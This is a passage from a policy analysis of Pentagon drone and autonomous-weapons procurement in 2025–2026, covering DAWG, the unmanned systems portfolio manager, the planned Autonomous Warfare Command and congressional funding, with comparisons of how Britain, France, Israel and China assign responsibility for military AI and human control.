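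When the deadline passed in August 2025, the Pentagon had received hundreds of drones instead of thousands. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that some of the chosen models were unreliable, while others cost too much or took too long to build in large numbers. Officials had also struggled to find software that could direct drones from different makers as one group.

The first of these problems arose partly because Hicks's staff saved time by choosing from existing drones, which tied them to the prices and factories of 2023. The software problem was an older one, incompatible equipment, and the team could do little to fix it without authority over the services' programmes. Replicator also had only two years, and the Pentagon can take longer than that to plan and fund an ordinary purchase.

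In 2025 the Trump administration handed the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* describes DAWG as a "pathfinder" for bringing AI, drones and the software that coordinates them into the armed forces. DAWG's initial budget was $225.9 million. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked Congress for more than $54 billion, about 240 times as much. The Pentagon's requests for all drones and defences against drones total nearly $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

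### What Congress has agreed to pay

Congress normally funds the Pentagon through annual appropriations, which make up its base budget. For 2027 the administration wanted $1.15 trillion for defence through appropriations and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. Inside Government Contracts noted that nearly all of DAWG's new money was in the reconciliation part. DAWG's growth therefore depended on a bill that Congress might never pass.

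That bill has made little progress. House Republicans proposed a version in July with $60 billion for defence, according to Mesa's *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (2026). DAWG's request alone would have taken about nine-tenths of that. The House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections. On 12 November President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

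Senators have proposed a much smaller sum for DAWG through the regular appropriations process. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises a spending bill that includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. Of this, $3 billion is additional money for DAWG and $2 billion is for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against hostile drones. If the bill becomes law in this form, DAWG will get about 13 times its earlier budget but about one-eighteenth of what the administration requested.

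The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the committee's reasons for preferring annual funding to one-off reconciliation money. Companies invest in factories when they expect steady orders, and a single large payment doesn't lead them to expect any. When Congress misses its deadlines and passes a stopgap budget, the stopgap extends annual programmes but not those funded through reconciliation. The Pentagon has also spent reconciliation money slowly. Almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation law, the department had committed only half of the defence funds in it.

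These objections are especially strong for small drones. One large payment can buy a warship that lasts for decades, but small drones need frequent replacement because troops lose many of them and enemies learn to jam them. The best argument for a one-off payment is that it could pay for the first factories, leaving annual budgets to pay for the drones. This works only if Congress then provides those budgets.

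The senators also spread the money for DAWG and the task force across the services' accounts, to keep drones a priority for the whole force. This left the services holding funds that another official was supposed to direct under an order Hegseth had signed in June.

### The memorandum of June 2026

On 29 June 2026, Hegseth signed the memorandum creating the unmanned systems portfolio manager. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* traces this kind of post to July 2025, when General Michael Guetlein took charge of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States. Other officers later received similar posts for submarines and for a group of major Air Force programmes that includes the B-21 bomber. The drone post has the widest scope of these, according to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military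 services* (Scanlon, 2026).

The manager reports to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and, on drone purchases, outranks everyone below Feinberg. That includes the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, normally the department's chief buyer, whom Hegseth told to support the manager. Feinberg also chairs an executive board that includes the service secretaries, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries. The services can raise objections at the board, but Feinberg, who hears them, is the manager's superior.

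**Milestone decisions.** For major weapons programmes, the law normally makes a service's own acquisition executive the milestone decision authority. The secretary can choose someone else if a programme is unusually complex or urgent, and Hegseth used this exception to give the manager the authority. Hegseth or Feinberg can return authority over a single programme to its service at any time, so a service that dislikes the manager's decision can ask them to do so. The Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office of the 1990s lost its position after the officials who backed it left the Pentagon, and the new manager depends on even fewer people.

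**Budget direction.** That earlier office had its own programme money, whereas the new manager mostly directs money in other organisations' budgets. While the services are preparing their requests, the manager can order changes to any drone programme, in coordination with the service's secretary and within the department's planning guidance. This addresses the auditors' 2009 complaint that the department compared the services' requests too late. Once Congress has voted the money, the manager can direct how the services distribute it. Moving it to a different purpose may require formal reprogramming, which goes through the department's comptroller and, for larger sums, through committees of Congress.

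The Department of War requires the manager to set and enforce common standards for "all" of its unmanned systems. These must include open architectures, which are published designs that let a buyer replace one company's radio or software with another's. But the manager only coordinates on standards for programmes outside the portfolio, so it is unclear whether the Air Force could reject a standard for its largest drones. The manager also oversees operational testing.

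**Contracting.** The manager can choose which contracting office handles a purchase, and can act as its head if speed requires it. A Navy purchase could presumably go to an Army office with more experience of small drones. Hegseth encouraged using two faster methods. Under a commercial solutions opening, the government describes a problem without giving a detailed specification, and companies propose solutions. An "other transaction" is an agreement exempt from many of the usual procurement rules.

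**Marketplaces.** Several parts of the Pentagon had set up marketplaces, online catalogues where military buyers can find drones and related equipment. The manager is to combine them and must approve any new one. This could prove important because whoever runs the catalogue sets the rules for listing a drone and decides what data its maker must submit, which affects what thousands of small buyers see. DIU remains the main point of contact for companies.

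Hegseth also gave the manager the lead in dealing with Congress on these programmes. Officials elsewhere in the department must coordinate with the manager before they discuss drone development or purchases with lawmakers. In 2007 a senator helped the Army protect its drones from an Air Force takeover. The new rule makes it harder for a service to seek such help through official channels, though retired officers and companies can still call their representatives.

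The manager can hire staff directly, and the portfolio's jobs are exempt from the department's hiring freezes and staff cuts. The manager can also direct people from other organisations and contribute to their performance reviews, but they stay on their parent organisation's staff. Breaking Defense and Scanlon both found it unclear what would happen to the services' existing drone offices.

The following table shows the limits of the portfolio.

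| Area | Under the manager | Outside the manager's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Drones in weight groups 1 to 3, up to about 600 kg | Larger drones, including the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, MQ-25 and MQ-4C |
| Sea surface | Uncrewed boats and ships | The Navy's current medium unmanned surface vessel |
| Underwater | Uncrewed vehicles, in coordination with the submarine manager | None named |
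| Land | Ground robots | None named |
| Software | Autonomy, AI and swarming programs | None named |
| Defence against drones | Systems against air, land and sea drones | None named |
| All areas | Logistics and marketplaces | Existing major programmes and the use of forces in operations |

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is an Air Force jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The MQ-25 refuels aircraft from carriers, and the MQ-4C is the Navy's version of the Global Hawk.

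The weight limit excludes some of the drones that caused the worst disputes in the past. The Predator and the Sky Warrior would both be too heavy for the portfolio, though the Army's Shadow would fall within it. Hegseth may have had good reason to exempt large programmes, since changing their management during development can cause delay. He exempted only "current" major programmes, so a new one involving ground robots or small aircraft would apparently go to the manager.

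### Who runs the office

Hegseth did not name a director in June, but he set deadlines that run from the director's appointment. The director has 30 days to start hiring and 60 days to propose an organisation. Within 90 days, the director must list every programme that will move, with its cost, schedule and staff, and submit a plan for using the new powers. Another plan, due at 120 days, must set out the conditions a drone has to meet before mass production and a date for the office to reach full strength.

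Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, took leave from heading DIU around the start of October to lead the new office, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*. Vincent also reports that Evangelista, an experienced federal contracting official, leads the office's purchasing. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately answer Vincent's questions about which posts on the team were filled.

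It is unclear whether West formally holds the director's post, and so whether the time limits have started. If they started on 30 September, when Hegseth gave West a leading role in the wider drone effort, the organisation plan was due on 29 November. The list of programmes would be due on 29 December and the last plan on 28 January 2027. None of these documents appears to be public. The list matters most to the services, because until the director finishes it, a programme manager in the Army or Navy can't be sure who decides on the programme's next stage.

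### From a subordinate command to a four-star one

The portfolio manager buys drones but has no authority over their use in war. Hegseth's planned command is meant to handle both purchasing and wartime use, and the plan expanded during 2026.

On 29 April Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, Inside Government Contracts reported. Such a command brings together several services under a larger combatant command, as the one for American forces in South Korea does. Southern Command, which directs US forces in Latin America and the Caribbean, had just announced its own autonomous warfare command, and observers at first could not tell whether Hegseth meant that one. A Southern Command spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the new command would use autonomous, semi-autonomous and other unmanned platforms.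 It was planned to carry out operations against drug cartels and help after disasters, among other tasks.

On 30 September, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a full combatant command under a four-star officer. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He also said that no single type of drone wins wars. He wanted operators, engineers and companies to work together and change designs quickly, with more purchasing decisions made close to front-line units.

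A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. West is its chief executive and is responsible for resources, risk and scale. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who has developed uncrewed boats and aircraft, is chief operating officer and works on problems of combat use. In an open letter to the forces and industry in October, the two proposed judging the command by how quickly it turns a problem in the field into a working solution that factories can mass-produce, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

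Speed is a reasonable measure, because in Ukraine a drone can become useless within months. But it leaves out whether the solution worked for long and what it cost. The office for countering roadside bombs also measured its output but not its overall effect. In his September memo, Hegseth mentioned the "cost exchange", which compares a weapon's cost with what the enemy spends to defeat it or loses to it. Project Agincourt would need to record that figure for each drone, along with the delivery time, to judge whether its fast purchases were good.

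West and Strasiser set the timetable on 30 November in a one-page memo that Vincent obtained. They planned to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics careers by 4 December, then finish the talks with Congress by the end of the month. The Pentagon is to give Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, almost nine months before the command's target date. On this schedule, the interim team will settle much of the command's design before the commander arrives. The Senate, which will have a Democratic majority from January, must also confirm a four-star commander.

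### What "service-like authorities" means and what needs a law

The phrase "service-like authorities" has no fixed legal meaning. The closest model is Special Operations Command. A separate statute gives its commander the power to prepare a budget, train forces and buy equipment that only special operations troops need. The Army, Navy and Air Force still recruit those troops, pay them and supply their ordinary equipment. Other combatant commanders generally fight with what the services provide.

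This model works because Special Operations Command buys a fairly narrow range of equipment. A parachutist's special rifle has little effect on the rest of the Army. But small drones are becoming ordinary equipment for infantry, artillery and ships, so a drone command with the same powers could shape how every service fights. The services could lose much more to it than they did to the special operations forces.

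Special Operations Command also has a civilian overseer in the Pentagon. Newsroom America reported that Hegseth wants to raise that official to the equivalent of a service secretary, a change Congress would have to approve. If Autonomous Warfare Command receives similar money and buying powers, it will need a civilian to review its budget and contracts. The portfolio manager could do this, but West now leads both the manager's office and the team designing the command.

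Only some parts of the plan need Congress to act. A general statute already lets the president establish a combatant command, and Trump used it to order the creation of Space Command in 2018. The defence secretary can assign staff and delegate some existing powers. Only Congress can appropriate money or give the command lasting powers of its own, like those of Special Operations Command.

If Congress passes nothing and Hegseth falls back on delegation, the command could still open on time with borrowed staff and buying powers. A later secretary could withdraw them by signing an order, whereas powers in a statute would last until Congress changed the law. Critics of the plan might therefore prefer delegation, which would let the Pentagon try the arrangement before making it permanent.

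The start-up money is also uncertain. It was to come from the reconciliation bill, which has stalled, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

### The command in the 2027 defence bill

Congress would most likely create the command in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises programmes and spending. A separate appropriations law provides the money.

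In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill provided for a robot-warfare combatant command under a four-star general, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). This went further than the subordinate command Hegseth had promised in April and was close to what he announced in September, so his plan had some support in Congress from the beginning. When the House passed its bill on 22 July, Hegseth was still publicly proposing the subordinate command.

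On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published negotiated text based on both bills. The House and Senate each released a version that day and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The committee's brief announcement does not list the provisions or indicate whether negotiators kept the command. Both chambers must still pass the same text and the president must sign it before any provision on the command takes effect.

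Congress is also writing its own rules on matters that Hegseth gave to the portfolio manager. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on a framework to make certain small drones work together and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Another section would change the responsibilities of DIU, the manager's link to industry. The part on Army programmes would set standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. If these sections become law, the manager will have to make the department's common standards consistent with them.

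### One purchase under the new arrangement

Suppose that in late 2027 a new kind of jamming defeats the small attack drones used by Army and Marine units in the Pacific, and the units need 20,000 replacements with better guidance. If the command has opened as planned, four organisations will share the purchase.

| Step | Portfolio manager | DAWG | Autonomous Warfare Command | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
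| Requirement | Develops and refines it | Advises on what is possible | Brings the problem from the field | Write their own requirements |
| Trials | Oversees them | Tries out drones and control software | Links operators with makers | Supply troops for the trials |
| Budget | Directs changes to requests | Has some funds of its own | Seeks a budget of its own | Hold most of the money |
| Purchase | Approves milestones, chooses the contracting office | Passes successful designs on | Seeks its own buying powers | Carry out the purchase |
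| Training | Oversees the development of tactics | Shares lessons from trials | Guides robotics careers | Train and pay operators |
| Use in battle | No role | No role | Still to be settled | Provide units to commanders |

The Pentagon has not published a division of work, but this one is likely. DAWG and the manager are the least likely to clash, because Hegseth put DAWG's missions and funds under the manager in June, although its staff stayed where they were. DAWG can test several guidance systems, and the manager can then order the best one in large numbers.

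The requirement could cause more trouble, because the command's planners want front-line units to directly influence what the Pentagon buys, while the Army has its own staff for deciding what its soldiers need. The Army may want a drone that also suits its forces in Europe, but the command may prefer one that works in the Pacific now. The manager can refine the requirement, but a civilian official will find it hard to refuse a four-star commander with a wartime need.

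If Congress gives the command buying powers like those of Special Operations Command, both the command and the portfolio manager could claim the right to decide which drones to order. The June memorandum puts the manager under Feinberg, but West reports directly to Hegseth as head of Project Agincourt. For now the overlap may help, because one person holds both jobs and can settle disputes between them. It becomes a problem once a general takes over the command and someone else is the manager. Congress or Hegseth could prevent this by making the manager the command's buyer, or by limiting the command to urgent orders below a fixed sum.

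Budget rules are the services' best means of resisting the manager. If Congress pays for the drones through Army and Marine Corps accounts, the manager can direct those services to spend the money on the common design. But the manager can't freely move Army money to the Marines, and a service can slow a purchase by questioning whether the order fits the purpose Congress approved. The Air Force and Army delayed the merger of their Predator programmes for more than a year by less formal means.

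The last dispute is over who would command drone operations in battle. The two main kinds of combatant command are those that direct operations in a region and those that provide a particular capability worldwide, as Transportation Command does with aircraft and ships. Autonomous Warfare Command would be the second kind, so the simplest arrangement would be for it to prepare drone units and lend them to the commander in the Pacific. If it instead ran its own drone operations there, two four-star officers could be directing weapons in the same area. Southern Command has already taken a different approach by setting up an autonomous warfare command within its own region.

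### How the services and critics have responded

The services have publicly backed the plan. Their secretaries appeared with Hegseth and West at an Army conference on 14 October, where Hegseth said each service would set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A component command is the headquarters through which a service supplies forces to a combatant command.

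The Army had moved even earlier. The day after the Quantico speech, acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and the appointment of an acquisition executive for autonomy, Demarest (2026) reports in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*. Telle told Demarest that the Army was "done with the bureaucratic inertia holding back modernization". The executive's first priorities include autonomous weapons and combat vehicles, resupply boats, and systems for surveillance and targeting. The portfolio manager is also responsible for several of these.

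Telle's order can be read as support for Hegseth's plan, because the manager will find it easier to deal with one Army official than with many programme offices. The order also gives the Army a larger organisation to defend if the central office weakens. The Navy's decision in August to put its robotic systems under one manager could have the same effects. The Army had already reorganised its acquisition offices in 2025, when it placed autonomy under an executive who also handled aircraft, so its drone programmes have changed hands twice in about a year.

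Outside critics worry mainly about money and oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that former defence officials and contracting experts told The Intercept the command invited waste, fraud and abuse. The Intercept also reported that the design of the command's purchasing powers would frustrate effective oversight. The experts had similar concerns about Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in the same speech. Its leaders are Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells the Pentagon drones and the software that controls them.

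The Pentagon had released few details by then, so the critics were judging only an outline. Their criticisms still carry some weight because the request was so large. The administration wanted to give DAWG about three times as much in one year as the office for countering roadside bombs had received in total by 2012, and auditors could not find a complete list of that office's projects. If the Pentagon shares the portfolio manager's 90-day list, Congress would have a record of drone projects before the largest orders begin. Lawmakers could make some of the money conditional on receiving the list.

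## How Britain, France, Israel and China divide the work

Britain, France and Israel each buy most of their weapons through a national procurement organisation, so none had to take drone purchases away from the services as Hegseth did in June 2026. Their newer offices for AI and drones mainly set standards, write software or fund research. In China the services do much of their own buying under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces.

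Of the four countries, Britain has published the most detailed account of which officials are responsible for military AI. Public information about the other three comes largely from official announcements and outside studies, the latest from 2025, so some details may have changed.

### Britain's four areas

In its 2022 AI strategy, Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". The head office set policy, each part of the ministry pursued the AI it needed, and Strategic Command was supposed to make the results work together.

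Ministers have since reorganised the whole ministry. The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) describes merging seventeen organisations into four areas, headed by the permanent under-secretary (the ministry's top civil servant), the Chief of the Defence Staff, the Chief of Defence Nuclear and the National Armaments Director. Budget holders in each area answer to the permanent under-secretary for their spending. The permanent under-secretary must also judge a new programme affordable before work starts, because the ministry had often begun projects it could not pay for.

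The services still have much influence over what they get. The Royal Navy, for example, led the change from two planned classes of warship to a mixed fleet of crewed and uncrewed vessels. A new Military Strategic Headquarters under the Chief of the Defence Staff sets priorities for all the forces. Strategic Command is part of this headquarters and was renamed Cyber & Specialist Operations Command in July 2025, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament.

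The National Armaments Director's group buys the equipment and is responsible for it from early research to repair. The group includes UK Defence Innovation, an agency with a protected budget of £400 million a year for new technology. techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) lists four older innovation bodies absorbed into the agency, and reports that the agency agrees its priorities with the Military Strategic Headquarters.

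Britain has also made defence buying faster, at least on paper. Contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of six and a half years to award. Since April 2026, software, AI and off-the-shelf products have had a three-month procurement route, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026).

### Britain's central office for drone standards

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre. Maria Eagle, then a defence minister, said that June that it would "centralise work within the Ministry of Defence" (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). The review set a deadline of February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Uncrewed Systems*). The centre opened in Swindon on 12 June (Ministry of Defence, *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation*).

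Its powers are narrower than Eagle's answer suggested. The Ministry of Defence calls it the "central authority" for uncrewed systems, but describes its job as setting common standards, open architectures, data rules and methods of assurance (gathering evidence that a system can be trusted). It also leads work on how to regulate autonomy. The ministry mentions no powers for the Swindon body over budget requests, milestones or fielding, all of which the Pentagon's portfolio manager has.

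Most of the money is outside the centre too. Britain plans to spend more than £5 billion on autonomous systems over four years, of which the centre gets £310 million, or about 6%. At least £1.3 billion is for the navy's mixed fleet, and another £1.1 billion is for autonomous mine-hunting equipment that Britain is buying jointly with France. The Army, the commandos and special forces share £400 million for cheap, expendable systems, and £300 million goes to autonomous jets. The UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces backed by more than £5 billion* lists the programmes by service, and the Army's include up to 24 armed drones that are to fly alongside Apache helicopters by 2030.

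Britain buys weapons centrally and has a separate office in Swindon that coordinates drone work but doesn't control money. The drone task force the Pentagon set up in 2007 didn't control money either, and it failed to bring the services' programmes together. The Swindon office has a better chance because one group signs the contracts for all three services. If the National Armaments Director makes the office's standards a condition of every drone contract, a service can't easily opt out.

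More seriously, the centre has two jobs that can conflict. Ministers want it to help get new drones to troops within weeks, and it also writes the methods for showing that those drones are dependable. A separate body, the Military Aviation Authority, regulates the safety of military aircraft, but it deals mainly with airworthiness.

Several other teams work on the same problems. The Defence AI Centre supplies common AI services, expertise and good practice to the rest of the ministry, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*. An Uncrewed Systems Taskforce is to bring together people, data and machines to solve urgent problems, and may eventually become a new kind of combat team. Taskforce RAID, announced in June 2026, has £100 million over four years and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff. One of its four projects concerns swarms of AI-enabled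 drones, which could also fall within the remit of the Swindon centre and the Uncrewed Systems Taskforce. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* lists the Defence AI Centre among its partners as the "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre", while other official pages still use the older name.

### What JSP 936 asks of named officials

Britain's rules on responsibility for AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The policy covers everything from personnel software to weapons. It does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because the ministry thinks acceptability depends on how a team builds and uses a system.

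| Official or body | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Head of a service or other large budget organisation | Give direction on AI, and delegate only to competent people with enough resources |
| Executive board of that organisation | Send the second permanent under-secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that others can audit |
| Responsible AI Senior Officer | Make sure all the organisation's AI projects have suitable checks, and manage trade-offs between ethical risk and military need |
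| Senior responsible owner of a project | Tell that officer about any medium-risk or high-risk AI |
| Ethics manager (recommended for large or risky projects) | Work with the safety and quality managers throughout development |
| Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, in the head office | Write the policy on AI ethics and take referrals of the riskiest projects |
| Military and ministry lawyers | Advise at the start of a project and at later stages as needed |

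Every project also needs a written account, for each agreed use, of where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable. The team must review both if the use changes. When a system passes from a development organisation to a fighting one, the receiving organisation's senior officer must understand and accept the risk. That officer must also be satisfied that any foreign AI meets British policy.

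The team rates a project's ethical risk by the likelihood and impact of harm, and this rating determines how senior the approver must be. The organisation can approve its own project if the risk is minor or moderate. Projects with major risks go to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Those with severe or critical risks go to the second permanent under-secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers.

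This system is flawed because who approves a weapon depends on its residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the Army wants a drone that finds and attacks air-defence vehicles without a radio link. It might mistake a lorry for a missile launcher and kill the driver, which could justify a severe rating. The team then limits the drone to a small area and a 20-minute flight, and trials suggest that it rarely makes this mistake. The team therefore rates the residual risk as moderate, which allows the Army to approve its own drone.

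That may be the right result, since a good safeguard should lower a weapon's rating. But if the trials were too easy, the team has underestimated the danger and, as a result, avoided the senior officials most likely to question its assessment. The ministry partly guards against this by giving "special attention" to AI that causes physical destruction, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the policy unit must see every such weapon or only those with a high residual rating. The ministry could remove the doubt by sending every autonomous weapon to the unit, whatever its rating.

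JSP 936 also requires work on an AI system, or use of it, to stop if the system is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, and not to resume until the risk is manageable. Forces must withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until a review "at the appropriate level". The rule does not specify which official must give the order.

In Britain, Responsible AI Senior Officers make sure that procedures exist and that serious problems reach the right people. They do not certify individual systems or take charge of deploying them, and project owners manage most risks themselves. Seventeen bodies had such an officer by October 2025, including the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force and the ministry's main purchasing organisation, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). UK Defence Innovation, then three months old, was not listed.

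The Ministry of Defence introduced JSP 936 as an "aiming point", and told teams that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they would comply. A year later it described its progress as "at a formative stage". Large organisations wanted permanent staff to support their senior officers, who often relied on experts with other full-time jobs.

The ministry's contracts also lag behind its policy. Under JSP 936 the ministry must keep monitoring an AI system's performance and repeat its checks whenever someone modifies the model. CSIS found that the ministry had not turned these requirements into concrete contract terms, and that its standard clauses on intellectual property were not designed for training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Without suitable terms, an official with the authority to withdraw a drone may lack the data to tell that it should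 be withdrawn.

Outside advisers can't stop a project either. The ministry has had an AI ethics panel of academics, company engineers and campaigners since 2021. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February. The chief scientific adviser stood in as chair because the reform had left the permanent post unsettled. Members asked to meet more often, and wanted the ministry to give operators ways to disagree with a machine and to pay attention to the ethical risks of not using AI. In June 2026 the ministry promised a new strategic approach to AI and clear policy frameworks for dependable and responsible use.

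### France: an AI agency beside the procurement agency

France's central procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), dates from 1961 and runs weapons programmes for all the services. The services and the defence staff decide what they need, but the DGA has the engineers and contracts, so neither side can easily develop a major weapon alone. The head of the DGA manages the main equipment budget jointly with the chief of the defence staff, who also commands operations.

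In March 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then France's armed forces minister, announced AMIAD, a separate agency for defence AI. It began work that May with a planned budget of about €300 million a year. It reports to the minister and has a research site near Paris and another site in Brittany, close to a DGA information technology centre. AMIAD writes software itself, runs computing facilities and helps the services use AI, while the DGA remains responsible for the weapons that may carry the software.

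Under Lecornu's model, unlike the British one, the ministry employs many of its own AI developers. A ministry that writes its own recognition software can inspect and change it without asking a supplier. But if AMIAD writes the software and the DGA buys the drone that runs it, each may expect the other to check how the software and drone work together, and only the minister clearly has authority over both organisations.

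The minister also sets policy on autonomy, with advice from a defence ethics committee of officers and outside experts, which does not approve weapons. In 2021 the committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons, which France rejects, from partly autonomous ones that stay under a commander's control. France is close to Britain among the four organisational forms, with central purchasing for all weapons and a specialist AI agency that supports the services.

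### Israel: a research office and units that write their own software

Israel's defence ministry announced an AI and Autonomy Administration on 1 January 2025. The administration leads research on AI and autonomy for all the military branches. It is part of the Directorate of Defense Research and Development, which serves both the ministry and the armed forces. The General Staff and the branches set requirements, and a separate procurement directorate in the ministry signs contracts. The Chief of the General Staff commands the forces.

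Some of Israel's most important military AI has come from outside the formal structure, which consists of a central buyer and a coordinating office with research money. Intelligence units, above all the signals-intelligence Unit 8200, employ many programmers and have built their own tools, including software that helps select targets.

This arrangement lets programmers work near the analysts who use their software and gives them direct access to the data, so they can correct a fault within days. But a unit that writes a program with its own staff doesn't need a new contract, a milestone decision or a place in the research budget, which are the steps where most ministries apply their checks. The new administration can set conditions for a drone it funds, but its public description gives it no veto over software that an intelligence unit has written for itself.

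Israel has published little about how it divides responsibility for autonomy. The ministry has released nothing comparable to JSP 936, and much of what is known about the units' tools comes from journalists and former soldiers. This makes it hard to tell whether the administration brings the units' work together or is just another developer.

### China: central command and scattered purchases

Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, reorganised the Chinese armed forces from late 2015. The Commission sets the overall direction, joint theatre commands run operations, and the services raise, train and equip the troops. Within the Commission, the Equipment Development Department plans and supervises weapons purchases for all the forces, and the Science and Technology Commission guides early research. The services have their own equipment departments, which run programmes and deal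 with suppliers. In April 2024 Xi abolished the Strategic Support Force, which had run space, cyber and information units, and put its main parts directly under the Central Military Commission.

Published purchasing notices give a partial view of how China's military divides the work. In *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020. The contracts they could see were spread widely among 273 suppliers, an average of about 1.3 each. The same centre's 2025 study of nearly 2,900 award notices from 2023 and 2024 found that state-owned defence companies and institutes still led, but newer private firms and universities also won contracts.

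These notices are weak evidence about autonomous weapons. The military keeps its most sensitive purchases secret, and those probably include many weapons. Counting contracts also gives a small software order the same weight as a large production order. A long list of suppliers does not prove that many offices decide what to buy, since one department could hire hundreds of companies.

China probably combines central direction with purchases by the services and their units, which would put it between the coordinating and controlling forms. Chinese leaders can impose a common standard more easily than Western ministers because no legislature defends a service's budget. But they can still end up with siloed development if the units below them buy similar systems separately.

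### Who could stop a weapon without adequate human control

| Question | Britain | France | Israel | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets requirements? | Services and the Military Strategic Headquarters | Services and the defence staff | General Staff and branches | Services, within the Commission's plans |
| Who holds the money? | Budget holders in four areas | Defence staff and DGA jointly | Mainly the defence ministry | The Commission and the services |
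| Who buys? | National Armaments Director's group | DGA | Ministry's procurement directorate | Services, under the Equipment Development Department |
| Who writes policy on autonomy? | Head office's AI and autonomy unit | Minister, with an ethics committee | Unclear in public | Unclear in public |
| Who commands? | Chief of the Defence Staff | Chief of the defence staff | Chief of the General Staff | Theatre commands, under the Commission |
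| Who could most clearly stop a weapon? | Second permanent under-secretary or ministers | Minister | Chief of the General Staff or defence minister | The Commission |

In all four countries, senior leaders can cancel a weapon. The harder test is whether anyone below them must check for inadequate human control and has the authority to act on it.

Outsiders can see no such office in China. The Equipment Development Department could presumably block a purchase, but it also has to deliver new weapons. Its record on oversight is poor. In July 2023 it asked for reports of corruption in military purchasing since October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had led the department for most of that period, lost his post as defence minister three months later.

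An Israeli commander can refuse to use a tool, and military lawyers can advise against it. The defence ministry's research directorate can also withhold money from a drone that the ministry develops. When a unit writes its own software, however, the decision may stay within the chain of command that wants to use it.

France has a stronger check before purchase because engineers at the DGA, its procurement agency, can reject a weapon that does not meet the specification. This check protects human control only if the specification covers what the operator must be able to see, decide and stop. If the defence staff leaves those requirements out, a drone with too little human control can still meet its contract.

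Of the four countries, Britain comes closest to making clear who is responsible. For the highest risks, JSP 936 names a senior civilian who does not run the programme and who can withhold approval before a drone reaches the troops. At lower risk ratings, however, a service can approve its own weapon, and once a system is fielded, nobody in particular has the duty to withdraw it if it is faulty. The ministry could assign that duty in the next version of JSP 936 by naming the official who must order the withdrawal, and a deputy for when that official can't be reached.

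## How Ukraine and Russia organise drone forces in wartime

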